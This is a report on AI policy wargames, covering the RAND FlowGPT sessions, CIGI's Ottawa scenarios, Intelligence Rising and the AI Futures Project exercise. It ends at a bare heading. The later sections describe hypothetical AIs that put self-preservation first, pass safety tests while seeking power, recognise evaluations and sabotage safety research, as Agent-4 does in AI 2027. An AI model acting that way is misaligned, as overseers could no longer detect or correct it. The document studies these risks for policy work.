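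An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold is hard to set. Suppose a cyber agency normally handles 20 serious cases a week and can cope with 100. Attacks then double every week, so the agency gets 40 cases, then 80, then 160. If the threshold is 100, ministers meet when the agency already has 60 more cases than it can handle. A threshold of 40 would bring them together two weeks earlier. But an ordinary software flaw could also produce 40 cases in a bad week, and after several false alarms ministers may start sending their deputies.

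Officials would also have to decide what to count. If the Paris Peace Forum is right that attackers now normally use AI, a rise in "AI-enabled attacks" may show only that investigators have started looking for them. Counting effects, such as cancelled operations or halted payments, would avoid this problem. Officials could also measure the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it, which a capable model should shorten. Both measures depend on victims reporting quickly, and companies often prefer to keep quiet about a breach.

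### The open competitor

In the second turn, the officials learn of a rival model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The rival model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own computers.

This removes the leverage that the cabinet had in the first turn. When criminals use a model through a company's own service, the company can see their requests, and the cabinet can press it to close their accounts, tighten its filters and give its records to the police. None of this is possible when a criminal runs a copy on their own machine. Existing copies keep working even if the developer takes down the download page, and a skilled user can remove most safeguards.

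The new model also changes the value of the cabinet's earlier decision. If ministers had accepted the political damage and restricted FlowGPT, the criminals would move to the open model. Banks that had used FlowGPT to look for holes in their own software would have lost that tool, and the national champion would lose customers to a less careful competitor. A cabinet that had done nothing would look wise, but only because the organisers had written the competitor into the script. In a real crisis, restricting a model would still give the country time to make repairs before an equally capable open one appeared. The benefit would depend on how many systems it repaired.

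The two problems could also come from the same company. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a European government might discover that its own national champion had released a dangerous model that could not be withdrawn.

With no company left to pressure, defence mattered more. Officials' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to the AI model to staging mock attacks on critical systems. Restricting access does little once the open model has been released, but mock attacks can reveal weaknesses whichever model criminals use. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so officials could not decide what to protect first. The Robot Insurgency players had a similar problem because they lacked an inventory of vulnerable machines.

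Officials also concluded that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than issuing a broad warning or saying nothing. For example, a hospital can act if it is told which program to update that night, while a televised warning about AI-enabled crime would mostly frighten its patients.

Officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or widely, even with potential adversaries. Criminals attack companies everywhere, so wide sharing would protect more people, but it could also give a hostile government a list of flaws that others had not yet repaired. Officials wanted international frameworks that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations during the exercise were too slow.

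The FlowGPT sessions all used the same script about cybercrime, which probably explains some of the emphasis on cyberdefence. RAND has combined the findings of 17 games that it ran in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. The findings cover harmful effects of AI more generally and what players thought Europe would need to handle them. Some players may not have been European, since RAND includes games with a European scenario wherever they took place. The 17 games probably overlap with those in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which includes games called European Energy.

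### Five futures in Ottawa

The Canadian exercise took place in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. CIGI and the Privy Council Office invited about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies, and sent them a background paper beforehand. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to share what was said but not who said it. Groups discussed what the world might look like in 2030 and what governments could do about it. The discussions therefore show what worried the participants, but give little evidence of what they would decide if they had only an hour.

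The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties:

- **Progress:** AI might stall, level off, keep improving fast, reach AGI or go far beyond it. The last outcome is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks.
- **Control:** people might or might not be able to control the most advanced systems reliably.
- **Competition:** many developers, a few or only one might be at the front.

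Combining five levels of progress, two of control and three of competition gives 30 possible scenarios. The organisers chose five, favouring extreme ones because they reasoned that governments usually neglect them.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What participants feared | What they suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved, but it is more reliable and almost everyone uses it | Dependence on a few systems, and more dangerous lone attackers | Better coordination between departments, and sharing information with companies |
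| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks, and AGI may be one discovery away | Lost jobs, skills and public trust, with smaller countries caught between rival blocs | Licences for AI developers, and incident reports like those in aviation |
| Hypercompetition | Companies or states have two or more superintelligences that they can control | An arms race, and strikes by a side that misjudges its rival's lead | Careful export controls, and channels for sharing information between rivals |
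| Hyperpower | One company or state has the only superintelligence, and can control it | Nuclear war, or permanent domination by the owner | Sanctions, pressure from alliances and new international bodies |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction, and the damage from trying to prevent it | A treaty to stop anyone building it, offline networks and stockpiles |

Participants' remarks suggest that the version of Hyperpower in which China has the only superintelligence was among the hardest scenarios, though CIGI did not publish a ranking by difficulty. Some called the outcome "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits and had few ideas for dealing with it. Participants suggested watching for early signs, investigating whether China might open the system to others, and joining with other countries to press for safe terms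 of use.

The group that discussed an American monopoly worried mainly about a nuclear attack on the United States by a rival trying to stop it before the gap grew too wide. The reasoning is the same as the "use it or lose it" argument in Cyber Surprise, but Canadians have less say in the decision, and Canada lies under the shortest missile routes from Russia and China. The group's possible responses included economic sanctions on the system's owner. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so sanctions on an American owner could hurt Canadians more than the owner.

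Participants in the China discussion nevertheless regarded the United States as an ally whose values would make its superintelligence less dangerous. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that the pragmatic course would be "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". Without a better plan, Canada would be relying on that hope.

Participants in Rogue ASI had more ideas, though they doubted these would work. They expected events to move faster than officials could make decisions. They discussed destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, as the Robot Insurgency players had, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation. Some suggested citizen defence brigades and emergency systems that need no computers, borrowing from Cold War plans for surviving a nuclear war. They most wanted international agreements to prevent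 anyone from building such a system.

In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. Spreading control more widely would reduce the danger of tyranny, but it would also increase the number of developers who might lose control of a system. In CIGI's Rogue ASI scenario, reckless developers overtake cautious ones. The organisers considered it highly unrealistic that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. If they are right, it matters much less whether an American or a Chinese laboratory builds one first, because either would lead to the Rogue ASI scenario.

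### Triggers and early bets

Participants in Ottawa also wanted thresholds, but wanted to apply them earlier than the FlowGPT officials did. They called for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measures and an agreed response whenever a system crossed a threshold. A trigger based on capabilities could give a government months of warning, while one based on damage works only after the harm has occurred. Canada could count cyberattacks on its hospitals by itself, but it would need help from the company or the American government to learn what a model in California can do.

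CIGI also separates no-regret policies from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one of the futures. No-regret policies include protecting computer systems against cyberattack, and necessary bets include preparing a way to halt the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. CIGI recommends putting both kinds into effect as soon as possible, because the worst outcomes are so bad and the warning might be so short. Governments would normally start with the no-regret policies and only plan for the bets.

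Some of the bets conflict, however, so a government can draft policies for all of them at once but can't fully carry out every one. To prepare for AI Stall, it would remove rules that slow AI adoption. To prepare for Precarious Precipice, it might agree with other countries to limit adoption so that people keep their role in making decisions.

### What a government loses when the developer is abroad

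An American committee that distrusts a company's claims can at least send someone to check them, while a foreign government may lose access to the model altogether. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong*. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published days earlier, had projected such an order for 2029.

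The first column of the next table lists options that American players considered. The middle column is an inference about what would happen if the developer were in another country, and the last column lists related proposals from the European and Canadian exercises.

| American option | Difficulty when the developer is abroad | What officials proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Check a company's claims about its model | The company can refuse, and its own government may forbid it to cooperate | National experts able to evaluate models, and international monitoring |
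| Offer money, electricity or data | A leading foreign company may not need them | Using public funding and contracts to obtain information |
| Shut down dangerous systems | The government can disconnect machines at home but can't stop the model at its source | Reviews of cyberdefences, and specific warnings to exposed organisations |
| Sabotage or copy a rival's model | Few countries could do it, and the target might be an ally's company | Joint diplomatic pressure and, in Canada, sanctions |
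| Bargain with Beijing | A country without leading AI companies has no restraint of its own to offer | Agreements and communication channels prepared in advance |

The contrast could reflect the scenarios as well as the players' nationalities. American players talked about sabotage in a game about a rival state, while the FlowGPT officials were dealing with criminals and a company they had funded, so they had far less reason to discuss attacking anyone. RAND could separate the two effects by giving American and European officials the same scenario, as its standard format allows.

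The Dutch government has one strong lever of its own because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding machines or servicing might slow a foreign AI programme over months or years, but it would not stop criminals from using a model they had already downloaded.

Being able to test and use American models would help sooner. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that European security agencies can't keep relying on weaker European models for the sake of sovereignty. He notes that Germany's National Security Council has announced an AI Security Institute, and thinks such bodies should secure access for their governments. A commentator in CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, about an advanced Anthropic model, says Europe has legal authority but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test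 sensitive models. Britain has one, and agreed in 2024 to cooperate with the United States on testing. Such trust takes time to build, and the June 2026 order suggests that Washington could still cut off a government that had earned it.

Canadian officials also have to explain why they are planning for AGI at all. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research group, argues that Canada needs to plan because it won't build AGI, and a government that can't decide when the technology arrives or who controls it can rely only on its preparations. CIGI recommends that governments outside the leading AI powers lay the foundations now for agreements that the United States and China could join later. Canadian diplomats could draft inspection rules while neither power is interested, so that the rules are ready if a frightening incident changes that.

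## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of competition between states and companies

The participants in Ottawa discussed what might happen if rival powers raced towards superintelligence, while players of Intelligence Rising compete to develop AI over an imagined decade or more. Each player joins a team that runs a government or a technology company. A team can sign an agreement, secretly break it, and find out on the next turn what its rivals did in the meantime.

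*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 of these games. Its evidence is the recollections of the three people who ran the games, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. However, enough of the rules are public for readers to tell which patterns come from the players' incentives and which come from the game's design.

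### From a free-form role-play to four teams

In 2017, Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys ways of thinking about the future and identifies well-made role-plays as an important one. That conclusion led directly to the Intelligence Rising game.

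Avin's group had run more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants, by the time they described the method. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research in which both experts and novices predicted decisions in a conflict very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took the roles and interacted with one another made much better predictions.

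In the early games, players chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for, and the facilitator decided what happened. The organisers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10 percent likely. One three-player game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a basic income that kept most people content, and reports that somebody had built AGI. Fictional sources put the chance that it was safe at anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

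Free-form games produced such varied stories that it was hard to find patterns in them, so from 2019 the designers fixed the teams and added rules for AI research. They moved the game online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and added formal ways to win and lose to the online version. Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 players, though conference games had 20 to 60. The usual teams are the US government, the Chinese government, an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu).

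The designers tried adding other organisations in the free-form period, but those that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it directly had few useful things to do and seldom changed the outcome. A player's home-made version, *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### What a team does in a turn

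A turn represents about two years and takes about half an hour to play. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has AI talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power together.

Each team negotiates with the others, then makes two kinds of decision without seeing what the others decide. It chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as passing a law, hacking a company or blockading an island. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, at least one action must be public. The team must also assign all its talent to AI research or to products, and may keep that assignment secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' decisions at once, announces the public results and tells each team privately about its secret ones.

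Many actions depend on rolls of six-sided dice, where a five or six counts as a success. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent or power it commits, so larger efforts are more likely to work but never certain to. For freeform actions, the facilitator judges how much would be enough.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries must come before others. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Successful research unlocks the next technology and its cards. For example, an early general language model adds one unit of talent, then lets a company sell a text-completion product for more budget or a government automate propaganda for more soft power. Some applications also create a "concern", a harmful side effect that stays in play until somebody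 deals with it.

Research at the fourth and last level can lead to either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do roughly as much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative", meaning that they would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

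The slides give two ways to win and two ways for everybody to lose:

- A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest team's and stays there for a full turn.
- A team wins if it safely develops one of the two transformative systems.
- Everybody loses if global stability, a score that starts at seven out of ten, falls to zero.
- Everybody loses if somebody develops a transformative system without enough safety measures.

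When a team deploys a transformative system, the facilitator makes a final roll to decide whether it is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds.

### An invented turn

The following turn and its scores are invented. The example assumes that a research project needs one success and that a hacker needs more successes than the defender. Global stability is at six.

| Team | Public action | Secret action | AI talent |
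|---|---|---|---|
| **US government** | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Spies on Tencent | Safety research |
| **China** | Proposes talks on AI safety | Hacks Alphabet, using five points of cyber power | Safety research |
| **Alphabet** | Lobbies for lighter regulation | Poaches staff from a smaller company | Four units on the next level of language AI, in secret, and two on products |
| **Tencent** | Funds university scholarships | Helps China look for weaknesses in Alphabet's networks | Products |

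Alphabet rolls four dice for its secret research. Each die has a two-thirds chance of failing, so all four fail about 20 percent of the time. One die shows a six, so Alphabet gets its breakthrough.

China then rolls five dice for the hack against Alphabet's two, which gives it about a 65 percent chance of success. The hack succeeds without American spies detecting it, and the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they now have a copy of Alphabet's research.

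Everyone at the table hears about the visas, the lobbying, the scholarships and the offer of talks. They also hear that Alphabet's latest product has put many office workers out of a job. Neither government had a spare action to help those workers, so global stability falls to five.

The teams start the next turn with different beliefs. Alphabet thinks it alone has the new technology, while the American government thinks relations with China are improving. China knows that an American company is secretly racing ahead, and has reason to wonder whether the American government knows too.

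Alphabet could have protected itself by pooling its defences with the government's. The four extra dice would have lowered China's chance of success to about 30 percent. But pooling would have used up an action, and the government would probably have asked what Alphabet was so anxious to protect.

### How the researchers collected their findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what decision-makers should understand about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views.

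The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and ranking how strongly 11 themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, had featured. Facilitators did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

Before the study, Alexander Saeri, the one co-author who hadn't run any games, gave each facilitator a document of their own forms. Each facilitator wrote a separate list of answers to the three questions. Saeri then led a session in which the three of them grouped the answers and discussed what each group meant. The separate lists reduced the risk that one person's opinion would set the agenda, although the facilitators had been comparing notes for years.

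This method can show that something happened often enough for people to remember it, but it cannot give reliable frequencies. The study mostly uses phrases such as "in most games" and "a large minority". Dramatic endings are also easier to remember than dull ones, especially when nobody recorded the outcomes on a form.

Few of the players were typical officials. In at least ten games, more than half of them already worked on AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. The five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI risk. Even so, the players rarely behaved cautiously once they were competing.

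### Why the teams raced

Companies raced almost every time they did their research in public. In most games, governments also raced indirectly by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Governments competed directly in a large minority of games. To do so, they usually had to take over a company, because companies were better at research.

A company that leads in AI attracts more talent, and talent makes the next discovery more likely. Under the game's dice rules, a team with two units of talent on a project has a 56 percent chance of at least one success, while a team with four has an 80 percent chance. If the success brings another unit, the gap grows. Knowing this, players spent much of their effort on recruitment. Alphabet teams opened research centres in Europe and Africa, and Tencent teams ran recruitment drives through the company's video games.

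Several rules encourage teams to race. A team must assign all its talent every turn, so it can slow down only by moving researchers to products or safety. The slides offer no way for all four teams to win together. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly to jolt players and partly to keep the politics familiar. To their chagrin, the faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

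But the formal ways of winning can't be the whole explanation, because the designers added them only in the online version. In the earlier games, Avin and colleagues had already seen players put all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and previous advances had proved dangerous. Seeing a rival's research succeed can be enough to make a player want to catch up.

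Company teams also treated safety as somebody else's responsibility. They spent a good deal of time telling both governments how important it was, while putting most of their own talent into getting ahead. As they approached a transformative system, they rushed to complete the missing safety research and urged others to help. If only one company works on safety, it loses ground to its competitors, but everybody benefits if the final system is safe, so each team would rather wait for another to do the work.

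No team that was ready to deploy a transformative system delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game and many players knew the subject well. Teams had spent three or four hours reaching that point, and waiting could let a rival win. A real company would have much more to lose than a team in a game, but it would also have faced years of pressure from investors and competitors.

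Often, more than one team reached transformative AI on the last turn. Each system needs its own safety roll, and the outcome is bad if any roll fails. If two teams each have an 80 percent chance of building a safe system, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent. A race can therefore make the outcome worse even if neither team becomes less careful.

### Agreements that came late or broke

Good endings nearly always required teams to cooperate when they had strong reasons to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found these endings most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements that let each side check the other. Pausing before anyone reached the final level also often helped, because it left time to test the technology.

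Most teams acted on AI safety too late. In the first turns, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and each government had only two actions to use. Players who acted on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals, as if one agreement were enough. When the danger became obvious, the leaders of the United States and China had only minutes to negotiate a settlement, and they had a good idea of how close each side was to winning.

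Late agreements are also weaker. A government that breaks a promise early in a game may lose its partners' trust for years, but nobody can punish a promise broken on the last turn. The game ends when somebody deploys a transformative system, so breaking an agreement is most attractive when the agreement matters most. The same could be true outside the game if leaders believed that nobody could punish the first country to build such a system.

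Few games had an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly, and in those that did, usually at least one team with a lot of AI talent cheated. The facilitator can run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it will comply. Cheating becomes harder the more effort the players put into verification. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

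The check makes players more likely to think of cheating, because the facilitator's private question reminds them that they can. Agreements are also less likely to hold when they have more parties. If two governments and two companies each have an 80 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

One online game that Gruetzemacher ran shows how an agreement could fail because of the rules for winning. After the American team had negotiated for six years of game time, the teams agreed to stop most research on new AI capabilities. But China had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn, and it came close to the three-point lead that would win the game. The American players then agreed to ignore a violation by Alphabet, which was supposed to research cyber weapons that would keep China from winning. Alphabet instead openly researched human-level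 decision-making, one step short of AGI.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China won anyway, through its lead in cyber power, and later deployed a safe transformative system. No one was about to build AGI when the Americans broke the agreement, which they did to stop China from winning on points. A real government might also panic at a rival's growing lead in cyber power, but it wouldn't be bound by a rule that a three-point lead held for two years meant permanent defeat.

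The facilitators came to think that an agreement has to both slow research and assure the losing side that it will keep its independence. Otherwise, a government that sees its rival about to deploy may reason as the players in Cyber Surprise did, and attack while it still can. In quite a few games the side in second place did attack, usually one government with its allied company. In a typical case, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the project.

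China would have to believe that American companies would leave it alone once they had a decisive advantage, and the United States would have to believe the same of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this would require technical safeguards inside the AI systems and inspectors to check that developers had installed them. They note that these inspections would need unprecedented cooperation on some of each state's most sensitive technology. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states kept their autonomy, despite their own commitment to Western values, because they thought it would be far better than a catastrophe.

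### Theft and cyber power

Theft of an AI model's weights, or of the methods behind it, was one of the most common events across all the games. Governments did most of the spying, but companies did it too. The study's examples include a Chinese operation to monitor and copy Alphabet's research, and a joint attack by the US government and Microsoft on a secret Tencent project. Players also used older methods, such as bribing a Western company's employees to reveal its research.

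Theft is attractive because the thief gains years of work in one action and can usually keep it secret. It also makes a research lead less valuable. In a surprising number of games, one side had better AI research and the other had more cyber power. If the side with more cyber power stole the research on the final turn, both sides could suddenly deploy a transformative system, reopening a race that one team thought it had won. Some victims realized only then that they should have used earlier turns to improve their security.

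In the invented turn, Alphabet lost its secret mostly because it defended itself with two dice. Real companies don't know their odds so precisely. They can also detect an intruder halfway, change their passwords or discover that the stolen files are useless without the engineers who made them. Theft is probably more decisive in the game, where one roll can settle it. The rules also allow only two actions a turn, so a team that uses one for defence gives up half of what it can do in two years. A real company can run a security department and lobby a senator at the same time.

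The facilitators thought that a build-up of cyber power was often more destabilising than a build-up of armed forces. Other teams can see ships and aircraft, but a team can increase its cyber power through secret actions, and its rivals may discover the gap only when somebody uses that power. Players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one, so a team that would never have bombed a laboratory was willing to sabotage it through its computers.

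### Crises that changed the game

In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Other teams playing China blockaded the island. American companies fell behind, and China sometimes gained if it could restart the factories. But the loss of the chips usually slowed AI development without stopping it, and left the American and Chinese governments less able to trust each other for the rest of the game.

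The game originally counted computing power as part of AI talent. The designers added a separate rule for it after a player asked them to. Combining the two may have hidden part of the problem, because a country can recruit researchers faster than it can build a chip factory.

Military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers and gave the surviving teams a reason to deploy their AI systems before their enemies could recover. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

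The facilitator could also introduce a crisis, such as a breakthrough by a start-up outside the game, or a discovery that becomes public and lets several teams race for the final level at once. Such surprises are plausible, but the facilitator chooses when they happen, and a breakthrough in the last half hour makes for a more exciting ending than one in the first.

The more gradual crises came from a steady loss of global stability, which often fell from seven to two or three by the fourth turn. This was partly by design, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments regulated them early or invested in foresight. If new products create three concerns a turn and governments have only enough actions to deal with one, two more go unresolved every turn. A group could therefore face a crisis even though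 no player had done anything hostile.

Rules also explain several smaller patterns. The rules in the last column come from the study, and the incentives are inferences from its examples.

| Pattern | Why players would do it | Rule that pushes them towards it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments react to the last problem** | Voters notice unemployment today, not a system that might exist in four years | Two actions a turn, while new concerns keep arriving |
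| **The Chinese government and company act as one team** | They share an opponent and gain from sharing research | China can take over a company more easily |
| **The US government struggles to control companies** | A rich company can demand favours for its cooperation | Nationalisation requires extra rolls to represent Congress and the courts |
| **American policy changes suddenly** | A new president wants to break with the last one | The US has an election every second turn, and China has none |
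| **American companies build autonomous weapons** | They want resources or lighter regulation in return | The weapons are a capability on the technology tree |

The second and third rows probably reflect real differences between the two countries, but the designers set the size of those differences in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' conclusion that China has more success in coordinating its companies therefore follows partly from their own rules.

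The election finding may also partly reflect how players portrayed presidents. Players usually made the United States less predictable after a Republican replaced a Democrat, and the facilitators connected this with broken agreements and bad endings. But they acknowledge that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

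Players also portrayed China as more careful about AI safety than American companies and at least as careful as the US government. Almost all the in-person games took place in Europe or the United States, where players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Their portrayal could therefore reflect how they expected Beijing to behave or how responsibly they wished their own governments would act.

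### Changes since the study

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on new research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this feature from their 43, so comparing those older games with the newer ones would be useful. Government players in the older games often struggled to think of effective regulations. If players with the policy tree act earlier, a shortage of ideas caused some of the earlier delay, and experts could give real governments ideas in advance. If they are just as slow, the pressure to keep up with a rival is the more likely cause.

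CSER lists five versions of the game, including a board game for teaching and a free-form one for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game's development since 2022. It has also worked with Google DeepMind on a separate game about how AI may affect science. Brammer, Vora and colleagues write in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people had played Intelligence Rising, including employees of governments, technology companies and think tanks.

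According to SXSW London's conference announcement, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, the science game lets players test the next five years of AI for scientific discovery and see where differing timelines, incentives and priorities cause friction. It is closer to the narrower games about particular risks that Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend for policymakers. In a game about the whole future of AI, one facilitator has to judge military strategy, corporate law and computer science within the same half hour. A specialist could tell players whether their plan would work if the game covered a single danger, such as the theft of a model.

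## The AI Futures Project exercise: superintelligence within a few years

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI, runs an exercise that covers two or three years at most, a period in which its staff expect an intelligence explosion. The exercise takes about an afternoon, as does Intelligence Rising, which covers a decade or more. One person plays the AI, whose goals the other players don't know.

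The exercise developed alongside *AI 2027*, a fictional story the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research during 2027 and builds AI that surpasses people at every task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers distrust, and the AI's successors kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people remain in control.

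The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They report that the games forced them to be more concrete than people usually are on this subject. In a game, somebody has to decide whom a superintelligence approaches, what it tells them and what happens if they check, whereas an essay can simply say that it outwits its overseers.

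The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people informed the story, and that over 30 have been run in total. Both numbers are compatible with the figure of 25, since the organisers have kept running the game. With eight to 14 players a session, 25 games would have 200 to 350 seats. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

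### Starting in April 2027

The game now starts partway through the story, in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than people do. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up in both countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, gave a timeline in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to oversee teams of AI coders and make discoveries, by mid-2027. By early 2028 he expected a superintelligent AI researcher, which would know more than people about building AI and design better versions of itself. Superintelligence in general would arrive soon afterwards.

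The exercise uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. If the multiplier is three, a company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI's help. A round of the game that represents four months then covers a year of progress at the unaided pace. If the multiplier is ten, the round covers more than three years. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of current AI progress, and the gains would shrink as the algorithms approached their limits.

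The organisers start the exercise in April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that they think comes close to a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene heavily before a company automates research engineering, or that any company will soon have good enough security to keep China out. The late start removes some of the players' best options, because they can't protect model weights that China already has or spend several years building trust, which often preceded the good endings in Intelligence Rising.

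In November 2025 the authors added a note to the forecast explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. They also think that progress during 2027 could plausibly run five times slower or faster than in the story. At the slower speed, the events of that year would take five years and span at least two congressional elections.

### One person plays the AI

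The roles include the American president, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading AI company, and some sessions also have a player for Europe. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, took part in a session with about a dozen people and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. In that session, one man played the entire AI safety community, and others played the president and the White House chief of staff.

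Each round lasts half an hour and represents a few months, during which the AI grows more capable at the forecast pace. Players can attempt almost anything, so the facilitator must decide quickly whether an unexpected plan works. Some players have wished they could trust these rulings more.

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The organisers leave this to chance because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The AI's goals can match what people intended, differ from it, or combine the two. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity.

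The other players would struggle to detect an AI that means well except when its survival is at stake. It will pass nearly every test, because few tests force it to choose between its survival and its good intentions. In another session, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed.

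*AI 2027* describes the evidence that might reach decision-makers in such a case. Researchers test OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, on tasks that are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises the tests and behaves well. But when researchers disrupt copies of Agent-4 with random noise, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms about deception, but these tools have given false alarms before. The researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them but can't prove it.

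Having a person play the AI changes how a loss of control can unfold. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the first sign is an attack, and the agents never communicate. A player acting as the AI can advise the president, bargain with China and wait. Agent-4 has little reason to attack or escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its own successor as long as it seems trustworthy.

Adler points out that no person can plan like a superintelligence, so real systems might find strategies that would never occur to a player. This makes the AI in the exercise too weak, but it might also be too strong in some respects, because the game has to represent abilities that the player lacks. A participant in a different session doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

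One person also has to represent an enormous number of AI copies. In one game, the copies on OpenAI's computers made up a fifth of the world's AIs at first and more than half at one point. They had much the same instructions, so it was reasonable to treat them as one faction. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Ordinary people had their own advanced AIs for part of the game, but these made little difference. Having one person represent all the copies would work less well if millions of identical models were each pursuing their own user's requests.

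### Outcomes without a tally

The AI Futures Project describes the results only in general terms. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. The organisers don't report how many games had each outcome, and there seems to be no published study of the exercise like the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues made of Intelligence Rising, so the accounts of individual sessions are anecdotal.

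Some of the general statements also reflect the exercise's design more than the players' decisions. Dice determine the AI's goals, so the number of games with a hostile AI depends on the odds the organisers chose. A game that starts with China using stolen model weights is likely to include more hacking.

An online version could produce better data, because the organisers could give thousands of players the same opening and change only the AI's goals or one leader's attitude. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is an appeal for a developer to build one, with language models playing the other characters and, eventually, millions of human players. A reader interested in the job asked for a description of the rules after finding very little about them in the project's published material.

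### When the government steps in

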